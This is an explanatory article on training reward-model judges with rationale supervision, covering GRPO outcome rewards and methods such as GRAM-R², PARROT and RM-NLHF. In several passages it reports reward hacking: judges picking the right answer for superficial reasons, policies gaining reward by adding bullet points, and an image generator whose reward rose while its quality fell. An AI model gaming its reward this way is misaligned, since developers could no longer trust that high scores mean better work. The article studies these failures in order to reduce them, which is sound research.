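# Training reward models with gold judgements and rationale supervision

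## How judges are trained and why a correct verdict can hide a bad reason

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates how good a language model's answer is. Developers mainly use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that fits a chatbot's answers to what people prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

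Some tasks need no reward model, because unit tests can check whether code works and comparing final answers is enough to grade most maths exercises. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a paper on making reward scores trustworthy, lists the tasks that these checks don't cover: proofs, partial credit, open-ended answers and most of alignment. A unit test can't judge a comforting message to a friend, for example. On such tasks the reward model is the only standard the policy has, so the policy learns from the reward model's mistakes too.

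### From preference pairs to written judgements

Reward models learn from preference pairs. A pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label that marks the better one. The label usually comes from people and sometimes from another model. The classic reward model reads one answer at a time and outputs a single number, $r$. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

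$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it shrinks as the preferred answer's lead in score grows. A lead of one point corresponds to a probability of 73 per cent, and a lead of three points to 95 per cent. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. For this reason, scores on different prompts cannot be meaningfully compared.

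The score also comes without reasons, so someone who sees only the score can't tell what it is based on. If the preferred answers in the training data happen to be longer, a model can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* lists length among the irrelevant features that learned rewards pick up.

A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers, writes out its reasons, and then names the better answer. The reasons are its rationale (many papers say "critique") and the final choice is its verdict. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, gave their judge a fixed routine. It first classifies the prompt as reasoning or chat. For a maths or coding problem, it writes its own solution and checks both answers against it. For a chat prompt, it writes weighted criteria, justifies them, and compares the answers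 on each. Either way, it ends by writing A or B between fixed tags, and a simple program extracts the letter.

It is not settled whether writing a rationale improves a judge's verdicts. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained generative judges and models that only give scores on the same human preferences. The generative judges were the most accurate, but the two kinds started from different language models, and one comparison by a judge used more than a hundred times as much computing as one score. Lambert, in the November 2026 version of the textbook, still says that generative reward models tend to do worse on reward-model tests. A less disputed advantage of rationales is that a person can read the judge's stated reasons.

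### Outcome-only training

Developers commonly train a judge in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce finished judgements one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In RM-R1, a stronger model wrote these judgements. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes its own judgements and receives a reward for each. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the model's full reasoning ability, while a judge that had only imitated examples tended to overfit to their patterns. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same order of stages.

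The reward in the second stage is usually as simple as a reward can be. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, write the standard version as

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict matches the label} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula doesn't include the rationale, so training with it is outcome-only training. Some developers, including Chen and colleagues, give a reward of −1 instead of 0 for a wrong verdict. Chen and colleagues also tried an extra reward for correct formatting, saw no significant difference, and dropped it.

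A reward is only a number, and an algorithm has to convert it into changes to the model. The most common choice for judges is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. Applied to a judge, it works like this:

1. Take one preference pair and let the judge write several judgements of it, say eight. Sampling involves chance, so the rationales differ and sometimes the verdicts do too.
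2. Read off each verdict and assign the reward, 1 or 0.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each judgement's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the judgement's advantage, a measure of how much better it did than its siblings.
4. Change the model's parameters so that judgements with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from the starting model keep the process stable.

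Suppose six of the eight verdicts are correct. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct judgement gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. (With −1 in place of 0 for wrong verdicts the advantages come out exactly the same, because the normalisation cancels the change of scale.)

In step 4, the algorithm assigns the same advantage to every token of a judgement, which may be several hundred words of reasons followed by a one-letter verdict. Only the letter determines the reward, but when it is correct, the update also raises the probability of the reasons.

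Two other algorithms recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on which GRPO builds, trains an additional model to predict the expected reward and compares each reward with that prediction instead of a group average. Lai and colleagues train their judges with PPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other, without a separate reward model.

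### The same reward for empathy and for bullet points

Lai and colleagues give a short example of what can go wrong. A user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. The first reply says that this feels awful, tells the user not to be too hard on themselves, and gently suggests, in a bulleted list, that they take a breath tonight, analyse what happened tomorrow, and remember that one bad moment does not define a career. The second reply explains that anxiety about public speaking is a physiological response involving the amygdala, advises more practice, and mentions exposure therapy.

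In an example from Lai and colleagues, a judge correctly picks the first of two replies, but its rationale is that the bulleted list breaks up the advice and is easier to scan than the second reply's dense paragraph. Lai and colleagues compare this with a gold judgement, which is a correct verdict together with a rationale they take as correct. In the gold judgement, the first reply is better because it acknowledges the user's feelings, while the second is clinical and insensitive.

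Both judgements end in the same letter, so both earn a reward of 1. If three of the six correct judgements in the group of eight above cite empathy and the other three cite bullet points, all six get +0.58. The update then makes the judge more inclined to argue from empathy and, by the same amount, from formatting. *Judging the Justification* (2026) starts from the same limitation, that supervising the verdict alone does not distinguish a well-supported judgement from a badly supported one.

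If all eight verdicts are correct, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the pair contributes no gradient, whatever the mixture of good and bad rationales. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such groups silent and locates them mostly among very easy and very hard prompts. A judge that gets a given pair right nine times out of ten will produce an all-correct group of eight about 43 per cent of the time. The share of such groups also grows as training succeeds, as *DAPO* (2025) observed in general reinforcement learning for language models. That paper's remedy is to discard the silent groups and sample more prompts until the batch is full. This saves computing, but for a judge it also discards the cases in which only the rationales are left to learn from. PPO has much the same problem, because once its extra model has learned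 to predict a reward of 1, a reward of 1 produces no update.

In mathematics, reinforcement learning on final answers works well even though it leaves the working unchecked, and it has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that judging is different because it has fewer possible answers. A random guess at a three-digit number is right about once in a thousand tries, so a correct result is good evidence of sound working. A verdict has only two possible values, so a random guess is right half the time. Developers often remove multiple-choice questions from mathematical training data or rewrite them as open questions for this reason, but a comparison of two answers can't be rewritten that way. Wang and colleagues found that mismatches between result and reasoning were very rare in mathematics,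 while about 20 to 30 per cent of judges' correct verdicts came with flawed rationales.

In another example, a judge compares two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution, rates both as factually correct, and prefers the better-structured one. According to the human critique, the rejected account contains historical errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI. The judge's verdict is right, but its rationale is false. This is a worse flaw than the remark about bullet points, which was true but irrelevant.

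A judge that reaches correct verdicts for bad reasons can cause problems when it is used to train a policy. In Lai and colleagues' set-up, the judge compares each of the policy's answers with a reference answer prepared in advance, and the policy receives +1 if the judge prefers its answer and −1 if not. The rationale doesn't affect the reward. In the presentation example, the same reply contains both sympathy and bullet points, so a judge that relies on either gets the verdict right. But a policy in training writes thousands of new answers, and many of them will have one without the other. If the judge relies on formatting, the policy can get the reward by adding bullet points to a cold answer, which is far easier to learn than tact. This argument assumes that the written rationale reflects what produced the verdict, which is plausible but not obvious and needs separate evidence.

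### How this differs from process reward models

A process reward model also checks reasoning, but the reasoning is that of a solver, a model working out an answer, rather than a judge. Lambert describes it as a reward model that outputs a score at the end of every step in a chain of reasoning, typically after training on labels that mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. Tests such as ProcessBench and PRMBench accordingly ask a model to find the faulty steps in mathematical solutions. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that finding faulty steps is a different ability from telling right final answers from wrong ones.

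Supervising a judge's rationale is different from supervising the steps of a solution. Suppose a solver drops a minus sign in the third line of a derivation. A process reward model should give that line a low score. A judge comparing this solution with a correct one should write that it loses because of the dropped sign, and rationale supervision checks whether the judge gave that reason or instead praised the other solution's layout. A derivation step is right or wrong on its own, but checking a rationale sentence by sentence isn't enough, because every sentence can be true while the rationale still misses the reason that decides the comparison.

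The terminology can be confusing because several papers on judges borrow the word "process". Wang and colleagues use the term "process reward" but explain in a footnote that they mean the critiques, not the judge's full chain of reasoning.

### The data and the tests

Most preference datasets contain only labels. HelpSteer3, released by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, is the main exception. For each of more than 40,000 comparisons, three to five people rated which of two answers was better and by how much, and each justified their rating in one or two sentences. The prompts cover general use, science and engineering, code, and 13 languages other than English. Annotators could search the internet but not use language models. The published preference averages the three ratings that agree most, and the dataset excludes comparisons where even those three were far apart. Researchers train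 judges on the dataset and test them on a held-out part.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can find the one good answer among four. It covers factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety, and staying on topic. A sixth part, Ties, has questions with several equally good answers. On these, a model should rank every right answer above every wrong one without strong preferences among the right ones. Most of the prompts come from real users and had not appeared in earlier tests. Lai and colleagues leave out Ties and split each set of four answers into three pairs. A random guess is right a quarter of the time in the original format and half the time in the pairs, so results from the two are not comparable.

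RM-Bench is the most relevant test for the bullet points. According to the HelpSteer3 paper, the bad answers in its chat portion are good answers from a strong model with an error inserted, sometimes by changing a single word. Answers also appear in concise, wordy and heavily formatted versions. An item counts as hard when the worse answer has the advantage in length or formatting, so a judge that goes by appearance will fail it. The other portions cover mathematics, code and safety.

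JudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick the correct one of two responses in general knowledge, logical reasoning, mathematics and coding. PPE, short for Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts, one with verifiably correct and incorrect answers and one that measures agreement with human preferences. It was designed to test how well such measurements predict the quality of a policy trained with the reward model. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model with a top score can still produce a poor policy if the reward model and the policy come from different base models.

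As published, all these tests score the verdict without checking the rationale, so the judge in the presentation example would get full marks.

Arena-Hard v2 tests policies, not judges, and Lai and colleagues use it to measure instruction following and conversational ability. The original Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult single-turn prompts from real users, and another language model grades the answers. A policy's result on such a test therefore also depends on a judge. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that the test becomes circular if the grader comes from the same family of models as the judge that supplied the training reward.

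## Rationales generated from known labels and imitated by the judge

Most preference datasets contain labels but no rationales, so a developer who wants to supervise a judge's rationales needs another source. The simplest is a language model, sometimes the judge itself. The model writes rationales for pairs with known labels, the developer discards the rationales that fail a check, and the judge learns to reproduce the rest through supervised fine-tuning. This method doesn't use a rationale reward. The quality of the judge's rationales depends on the model that writes the examples and the check that selects them.

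### The self-taught loop

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) adapted the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a 2022 method for training models on problems that come with answers but no worked solutions. Their judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It compared pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 61,000 preference pairs, and wrote its reasons for each comparison. The researchers kept the rationales that ended in the correct verdict, fine-tuned the judge on them, and repeated the cycle.

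After this training, the judge was right on 67.4 per cent of held-out UltraFeedback pairs, about the same as before. Mahan and colleagues then used the discarded rationales as well. They paired rationales that led to the right verdict with rationales that led to the wrong one and trained on the pairs with DPO, which raised accuracy to 73.9 per cent. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the DPO judge scored 81.9 per cent, against 77.8 for the untrained model. DPO probably helped more than imitation because the judge could already write everything in its imitation data, which included no examples of rationales to avoid.

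In this loop, the judge also learns nothing from pairs it always gets wrong. STaR addresses this by revealing the correct answer and asking for a justification, which for a judge produces a label-conditioned rationale. In Mahan and colleagues' test, imitating such rationales worked as well as DPO on pairs from the training dataset, but the judge scored below the untrained model on RewardBench. They suspect that the rationales were too unlike what the judge would write by itself, so it could not produce similar ones for unfamiliar pairs. This fits their results when GPT-4 wrote the first rationales. The judge scored only 69.6 per cent on RewardBench after imitating them, and 78.3 after two further rounds on its own rationales. But when a larger Llama model wrote the first rationales, the score fell from 77.1 to 63.4 over the same rounds, which the explanation doesn't account for.

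Huang, He and colleagues (2026) found the same limit to imitation in *Think-J*. Llama 3 8B scored 76.5 per cent on RewardBench after fine-tuning on 707 carefully chosen judgements by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. When they added correct rationales for a larger preference dataset, the score fell to 74.8. Their full method, which has two versions, reached 84.1. One version uses DPO and a helper model that is told which verdict to defend. The helper writes a mistaken rationale when the judge was right and a correct one when the judge was wrong. The other version uses reinforcement learning with a reward based mainly on the verdict. Since 84.1 is the better of the two versions' results, it does not isolate what the wrong examples add.

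Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, use a more elaborate filter. Critic-RM rates one answer at a time. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model writes ten critiques of each answer and gives a score from 1 to 10 with each. Yu and colleagues keep a preference pair only if the preferred answer has the higher average score. This check applies to the pair as a whole, so if the averages are 7.1 and 6.9, all twenty critiques pass, including any that scored the preferred answer too low or the other answer too high. The same Llama model therefore grades the surviving critiques, and only the best two for each answer go into training. (In a variant, it merges them into summaries.) The reward model first learns to write critiques, then learns to predict a numerical score from the answer and its critique.

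Critic-RM scored 90.5 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 86.4 per cent for a standard reward model trained on the same preferences. Without the filter, it scored poorly, especially on the difficult chat questions.

### GRAM-R²: a model that writes reasons for labels

All three of these systems start from a model's own idea of a good reason. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, start from human reasons and use them to train a separate writer. The training has four steps:

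1. Qwen3-14B, an open model, learns to justify a given label. Its training data are about 40,500 comparisons from HelpSteer3, in which GPT-4o has merged the annotators' comments into one rationale per pair.
2. The writer produces four justifications for each of a million labelled pairs that lack rationales. The developers keep the best of the four. The judge, a Llama model with 8 or 3 billion parameters, learns to write the rationale and the verdict without seeing the label.
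3. The judge labels 750,000 new pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The developers keep the 500,000 most confident labels, the writer justifies them, and the judge trains again on all the data so far. After three rounds, the training set has 2.5 million pairs.
4. The judge trains once more on the human rationales in HelpSteer3.

In the second step, a formula decides which justification is best:

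$$\text{Score}(z) = -\frac{\log \pi(z \mid s, l)}{\log \pi(z)}$$

Here $z$ is the justification, $s$ the prompt with both answers, $l$ the label, and $\pi$ the probability that the writer assigns to the text. Suppose a stock phrase about clarity and helpfulness has a log-probability of −80 when the writer is given the pair and −90 when it isn't, which gives a score of −0.89. A remark about a particular error in one answer might have log-probabilities of −100 and −200, which gives −0.5. The remark scores higher, although it is less probable, because it depends more on the pair. *ReasonGRM* (2025) also selects rationales by how likely a model is to generate them, using a measure called R*.

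On RM-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter GRAM-R² judge scored 85.7 per cent. Two baselines trained on the same million labels scored 79.2 (a generative model that writes only the verdict) and 76.0 (a classic reward model). The paper's headline gains of 6.9 and 10.1 points are slightly larger because they come from a majority vote over 16 judgements. The baselines also lacked the Stack Exchange pairs and the human rationales, so removing only the rationales from the self-training is a fairer test of what they contribute. When Wang and colleagues did this, the score fell to 80.4. It was 84.1 when the judge wrote the rationales itself instead of the separate writer. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having rationales, and a smaller part from the specialised writer.

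The choice of writer mattered much more in a smaller experiment with 100,000 labelled pairs. A judge trained on rationales from the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B scored 74.3 per cent on RM-Bench. The score was 64.7 with rationales from GPT-4o, which received instructions but no training on human reasons, and 66.2 with those from DeepSeek-R1. Training the writer on human reasons seems to have helped more here than using a stronger writer. Familiarity may matter too, as Mahan and colleagues suspected. The judge was itself a Llama model, and it scored 72.6 with rationales from an 8-billion-parameter Llama writer, against 69.3 with those from a Qwen writer of the same size.

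GRAM-R² also did well as a reward for training a policy. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with PPO and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to a standard set, after correcting for length. The win rate was 13.8 per cent with GRAM-R², 10.2 with the verdict-only judge and 7.4 with the classic reward model. The policy's reward and its score from a separate reference reward model both rose with GRAM-R², whereas with the baselines the reward kept rising while the reference score fell.

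### PARROT: a teacher that knows the preference

*RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to generated images. Its training method, PARROT (Preference-Anchored Rationalization), comes with a mathematical derivation.

Let $x$ be the user's request with two images, $y$ the human preference and $z$ a rationale. The student, which will become the judge, first writes a rationale and then predicts the preference. Its probability of predicting the right one is a sum over every rationale it could write:

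$$\log P(y \mid x) = \log \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

Nobody can compute a sum over all possible texts. The derivation therefore brings in a teacher that knows the preference and writes rationales with the distribution $q(z \mid x, y)$. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q$ turns the sum into an average over the teacher's rationales. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

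$$\log P(y \mid x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log P(y \mid x, z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x, y) \,\|\, P(z \mid x)\big)$$

The right-hand side is called the evidence lower bound. Its expectation term is high when the preference is easy to predict from the rationale. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the teacher's rationales are from those the student would write without knowing the preference. The goal of training is to make the expectation large and the divergence small, which raises the guaranteed minimum for the student's accuracy on the left-hand side.

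In practice, the teacher is Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that reads images and text. It receives the human preference as a hint, scores both images from 1 to 4 on aspects such as faithfulness to the request and visual quality, and justifies each score. To keep the expectation term high, the teacher then reads each rationale without the hint and picks an image, and the rationale is dropped if that choice doesn't match the human preference. About 72 per cent of the rationales for 80,000 pairs survive. A student with 8 billion parameters then learns to write the surviving rationales without the hint. Because the teacher is now fixed, minimising the divergence amounts to ordinary imitation.

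The student, RationalRewards, also learns to score single images so that it can serve as a reward for an image generator. For this, the teacher assesses each image separately, guided by the comparison, which it must not mention.

The table gives the share of human preferences that each model predicted correctly on three benchmarks.

| Model | Multimodal RewardBench 2, generation | Multimodal RewardBench 2, editing | EditReward-Bench | GenAI-Bench, generation | GenAI-Bench, editing |
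|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training (8B) | 59.4 | 61.7 | 51.9 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
| Student after plain imitation of the teacher | 57.4 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| RationalRewards (8B) | 64.2 | 70.3 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 80.1 |
| Teacher (32B) | 64.1 | 67.3 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 76.3 |

The student matches or beats a teacher four times its size. Wang and colleagues attribute its lead over plain imitation to the structured rationales. But in plain imitation the teacher doesn't see the human preferences, so the student also copies the teacher's wrong verdicts. RationalRewards learns from 80,000 human labels, minus those the filter removes, and that alone could explain much of the gap. Comparing it with a student trained on the same labels without rationales would be more informative.

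The tests on reward hacking, in which a policy finds ways to raise its reward without doing the task better, have a similar problem. When Wang and colleagues trained the image generator Qwen-Image with MultiReward, a reward that gives only a number, the reward rose while the pictures visibly deteriorated, and the generator's score on an image generation benchmark fell from 78.4 to 75.6. Training with RationalRewards instead raised the score to 82.6, and the reward on held-out prompts tracked benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues argue that a model that has to justify each score is harder to exploit. The result for the untrained teacher, which also writes reasons, supports this argument, since using it as the reward raised the score to 80.2. However, the models behind MultiReward and RationalRewards differ in more than whether they give reasons. For another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5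 Medium, training with RationalRewards also lowered the score for text in images from 15.2 to 10.1, while MultiReward raised it to 21.8.

### What passes the filters

A correct verdict is only weak evidence of a good rationale, because the judge may have guessed. Suppose a judge has sound reasons for its verdicts on half of 100 pairs and guesses on the rest. It gets 75 right, 25 of them by luck. Filtering by verdict keeps all 75 rationales, so a third of the training set consists of rationales for guesses. DPO also trains the judge to avoid rationales that make sound observations but end with the wrong letter.

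If the model writing a rationale knows the label in advance, reaching the correct verdict is no evidence that its reasoning is sound. A model told to defend answer A can nearly always find something in its favour. This matters most in the third step of GRAM-R², where some of the judge's own labels are wrong and the writer supplies reasons for them anyway. The confidence threshold reduces this problem. Keeping 700,000 pairs per round instead of 500,000 made the judge worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to unreliable labels. Their score for justifications doesn't help identify false reasons, because it measures how specific a text is to the pair, and an invented error in answer B can be just as specific as a real one.

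PARROT's check is stricter, since the rationale has to point to the right image without the hint. According to Wang and colleagues, the check removes vague praise, rationales that ignore the hint, and hallucinations (descriptions of things that aren't in the image). But its prompt contains only the user's request and the rationale, which includes scores and a winner for each aspect. The images are missing, although the formula conditions on them through $x$. The check can therefore catch a hallucination only if it makes the wrong image look better, so a rationale that praises the preferred image for a sunset that isn't there passes.

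The objective doesn't rule out empty rationales either. Suppose a teacher always writes "A is better" when people prefer A, and a student writes this sentence with probability $p$ and then always chooses A. The expectation term is $\log 1 = 0$, the divergence is $-\log p$, and the bound is $\log p$. This equals the student's log-probability of the correct preference, so the bound is as tight as it can be even though the rationale contains no reason. In practice the prompt prevents this by requiring a justification for each aspect, but it doesn't ensure that the justifications are true.

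The judge from the presentation example, which preferred the sympathetic reply for its bullet points, would pass all of these filters. Its verdict is correct, its reason is specific to the pair, and a reader can tell from the rationale which reply it favours.

There is some evidence that the rationales are useful despite this. Yu and colleagues gave a small Llama model critiques of answers to reasoning problems and asked it to correct the answers. It reached about 74 per cent accuracy with critiques from Critic-RM and 67 per cent with critiques from the model that Critic-RM started from. Wang and colleagues used RationalRewards to criticise an edited image and rewrite the user's request accordingly. On a test of whether edits obey physics, this raised the editing model FLUX.1 Kontext's score from 41.1 to 48.1, while rewriting the request without looking at the result raised it to 45.3. Irrelevant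 critiques would hardly have helped in either case. However, these averages don't show how often a judge with the right verdict misses the reason that decided the comparison. Measuring that requires something to compare the rationale with, such as the reasons people gave for the same preference.

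## RM-NLHF: rewarding overlap with human critiques

HelpSteer3 contains human critiques because its annotators had to justify their ratings. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues introduce RM-NLHF, which turns these critiques into a rationale reward. A second language model compares the judge's rationale with the human critique of the same pair, and the judge receives a bonus if the two overlap enough.

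### How many correct verdicts are lucky

A verdict has only two possible values, so a judge that guesses should be right about as often as it is wrong. If it gets 20 of 100 pairs wrong, it probably also guessed right on about 20 others, which is a quarter of its 80 correct verdicts.

Wang and colleagues found that 26.1 per cent of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, came with a flawed rationale, as did 44.2 per cent of those from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. Guessing alone would produce rates of roughly this size. On the HelpSteer3 test, Gemini was wrong on 18 per cent of pairs and the RM-R1 judge on 35 per cent. Guesses between two answers are right about as often as they are wrong, so luck should account for about 22 per cent of Gemini's correct verdicts and 54 per cent of the RM-R1 judge's.

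The match isn't exact, and there is no reason to expect it to be. The judge in the presentation example relies on formatting, which often goes together with quality, rather than guessing. If the better reply is also the better-formatted one in 80 of 100 pairs, a judge that looks only at formatting gets those 80 right for a bad reason.

An appendix to the paper puts the argument in terms of probabilities. With $x$ for the prompt and both answers, $c$ for the rationale and $l$ for the verdict, the probability of a whole judgement is

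$$P(c, l \mid x) = P(c \mid x)\; P(l \mid x, c)$$

This account slightly oversimplifies in saying that outcome-only training supervises only the second factor, the step from rationale to verdict, while RM-NLHF supervises both. Outcome-only training also alters the first factor, but without regard to whether the rationale is good.

### Asking a model directly, or giving it the human critique

A rationale reward needs an automatic way to tell good rationales from bad ones. The simplest is to show a language model the prompt, the two answers and the rationale, and ask whether the rationale is accurate. The alternative is to show it the human critique too and have it count the arguments that the rationale and the critique share.

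Wang and colleagues labelled the rationales in 49 HelpSteer3 examples as correct or incorrect by hand, then tested two ways of having gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge them. When they asked the model directly whether a rationale was correct, it agreed with their label 49 per cent of the time, which is about chance level. When it compared the rationale's core arguments with those in the human critique, agreement rose to 86 per cent.

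Those percentages correspond to 24 of 49 examples and 42 of 49. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, about 36 to 63 per cent and 73 to 93 per cent, don't overlap, so the human critique almost certainly helps for this model and these prompts, though the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The researchers also tried several versions of the comparison, using all arguments or only the core ones, and different formulas for the overlap. Each example changes a score by about two percentage points, so 49 examples are too few to rank versions with similar scores.

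Two doubts would remain even with a larger sample. The direct prompt asked whether the rationale was accurate, and the remark about bullet points in the presentation example is accurate. A prompt that asked for the decisive reason might have done better. The hand labels may also favour the comparison, because each example included the human critique, and anyone who read it before labelling would tend to approve of rationales that agreed with it.

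The comparison of core arguments works like this:

1. The comparing model checks whether the rationale makes the same point several times. If it does, the score is zero.
2. It counts the core arguments in the human critique, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice on their own. If the critique reports a fatal error, such as a critical factual mistake, only that error counts.
3. It counts the core arguments in the judge's rationale.
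4. It counts the matches. Two arguments match only if they have the same meaning and take the same side, so praising answer A for its detail doesn't match praising answer B for it.
5. It calculates precision, the share of the judge's arguments that match, and recall, the share of the human arguments that the judge found, and combines them into an F1 score.

With $m$ matches, $n_J$ arguments from the judge and $n_H$ from the human critique, the score simplifies to

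$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2m}{n_J + n_H}$$

A score above 0.5 counts as enough overlap. Suppose the human critique of the presentation example has one core argument, that the first reply acknowledges the user's feelings. A rationale that mentions only the bullet points scores 0, and one that mentions only the acknowledgement scores 1. If the latter also includes an argument the annotators didn't make, its score drops to 0.67. With two such arguments, it drops to exactly 0.5, and the judge loses the bonus. The extra arguments may still be sound, since HelpSteer3's annotators wrote only a sentence or two each and will have left things out.

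This also affects how to read the rates of flawed rationales, since this scheme counts a rationale as flawed when it overlaps too little with the human critique. If the comparison wrongly rejects one good rationale in seven, which is about the error rate in the 49 examples, a judge whose rationales were all good would still appear to give flawed ones 14 per cent of the time.

### A bonus on top of the verdict

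For pairs with a human critique, the judge's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is correct and } F_1 \leq 0.5 \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the verdict is correct and } F_1 > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. A correct verdict with a bad rationale still earns 1, so this is a bonus reward rather than a gated one.

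In the earlier group of eight judgements, three correct ones cited empathy, three cited bullet points and two were wrong. Outcome-only training gave all six correct judgements an advantage of +0.58. With a bonus of, say, 0.5, the judgements that cite empathy get +0.97, those that cite bullet points +0.11, and the wrong ones −1.61. The update still makes the bullet-point rationale slightly more likely, but it reinforces the empathy rationale much more strongly.

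The change is larger when all eight verdicts are correct. Under an outcome-only reward, such a group provides no training signal. If four of its rationales earn the bonus and four don't, their advantages become +1 and −1. The size of $\lambda$ doesn't affect these values, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and $\lambda$ cancels.

For the same reason, a small $\lambda$ doesn't protect the judge from the comparing model's mistakes. Suppose all eight judgements are correct and well argued, but the comparing model wrongly rejects one. That judgement gets an advantage of −2.65, however small the bonus is. If each good rationale has a 14 per cent chance of being rejected, independently of the others, about 70 per cent of such groups will contain at least one mistake.

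### Extending the bonus to pairs without critiques

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs, those from HelpSteer3, have human critiques. The rest, which include mathematics, code, safety and creative writing, have only a label. Wang and colleagues tested giving the bonus where a critique exists and rewarding only the verdict elsewhere. In a pilot experiment, they split HelpSteer3 in half and treated one half as if it had no critiques. The judge did worse than with outcome-only training on both halves.

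They blame conflicting rewards. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why adding information to half the pairs should do harm. GRPO compares a judgement only with others of the same pair, so a bonus on one pair doesn't make the judgements of another look worse. And the half without critiques got exactly the reward it would have had under outcome-only training.

Their solution is a meta-judge, which they call MetaRM. It starts as a copy of the judge, but its last layer outputs a number instead of text. From a pair and a judgement of it, the meta-judge predicts the reward that a comparison with a human critique would have given. Training proceeds as follows:

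1. Before reinforcement learning begins, the starting model writes eight judgements of each HelpSteer3 pair. The researchers calculate their rewards with the human critiques, and the meta-judge learns to predict these rewards by minimising the squared error.
2. At each step of reinforcement learning, the judge writes eight judgements of every pair in the batch.
3. For the pairs with human critiques, gpt-5-mini makes the comparison and the formula above gives the reward.
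4. The meta-judge trains on these new judgements and rewards.
5. The updated meta-judge predicts a reward $\hat{R}$ for each judgement of the other pairs. A correct verdict earns $1 + \max(0, \hat{R} - 1)$, with the bonus capped at $\lambda$. A wrong verdict earns 0, whatever the prediction.
6. GRPO updates the judge with the rewards from both kinds of pair.

A correct verdict with a prediction of 1.3 therefore receives a reward of 1.3 (if $\lambda$ is at least 0.3), and one with a prediction of 0.8 receives 1. Unlike the bonus from the human critiques, this bonus can take intermediate values. When the researchers rounded the meta-judge's output to all or nothing, the judge's average accuracy in the pilot fell from 55.5 to 54.7 per cent.

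The fourth step updates the meta-judge because the judge keeps changing. A meta-judge trained only on the starting model's rationales would have to score rationales that are less and less like them. On held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, a frozen meta-judge started about as accurate as an updated one but gradually got worse, while the updated one stayed accurate.

The effect on the judge's verdicts was modest. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks for the pilot's judges, which started from two open models. All versions used the human critiques for the half of the data that had them.

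| Reward for the half without critiques | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5 | 61.7 |
| Verdict plus frozen meta-judge | 54.9 | 62.7 |
| Verdict plus updated meta-judge | 55.5 | 63.6 |
| Updated meta-judge without the verdict | 55.8 | 61.4 |

Updates have to be small. With a higher learning rate and two passes over the data per update, the Qwen judge averaged only 54.1 per cent. In the last row, relying on the meta-judge alone gave the best result for Qwen but lowered the Llama judge's score on RewardBench 2 from 52.0 to 35.6 per cent. Including the label keeps the reward from depending entirely on the meta-judge.

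The updated meta-judge did about as well as human critiques for both halves of the data, so using it would greatly reduce the annotation needed. But both halves came from HelpSteer3 in the pilot, and it is harder for a meta-judge trained only on that dataset to predict what annotators would write about a mathematical proof or a short story.

### The accuracy gain is smaller than the printed one

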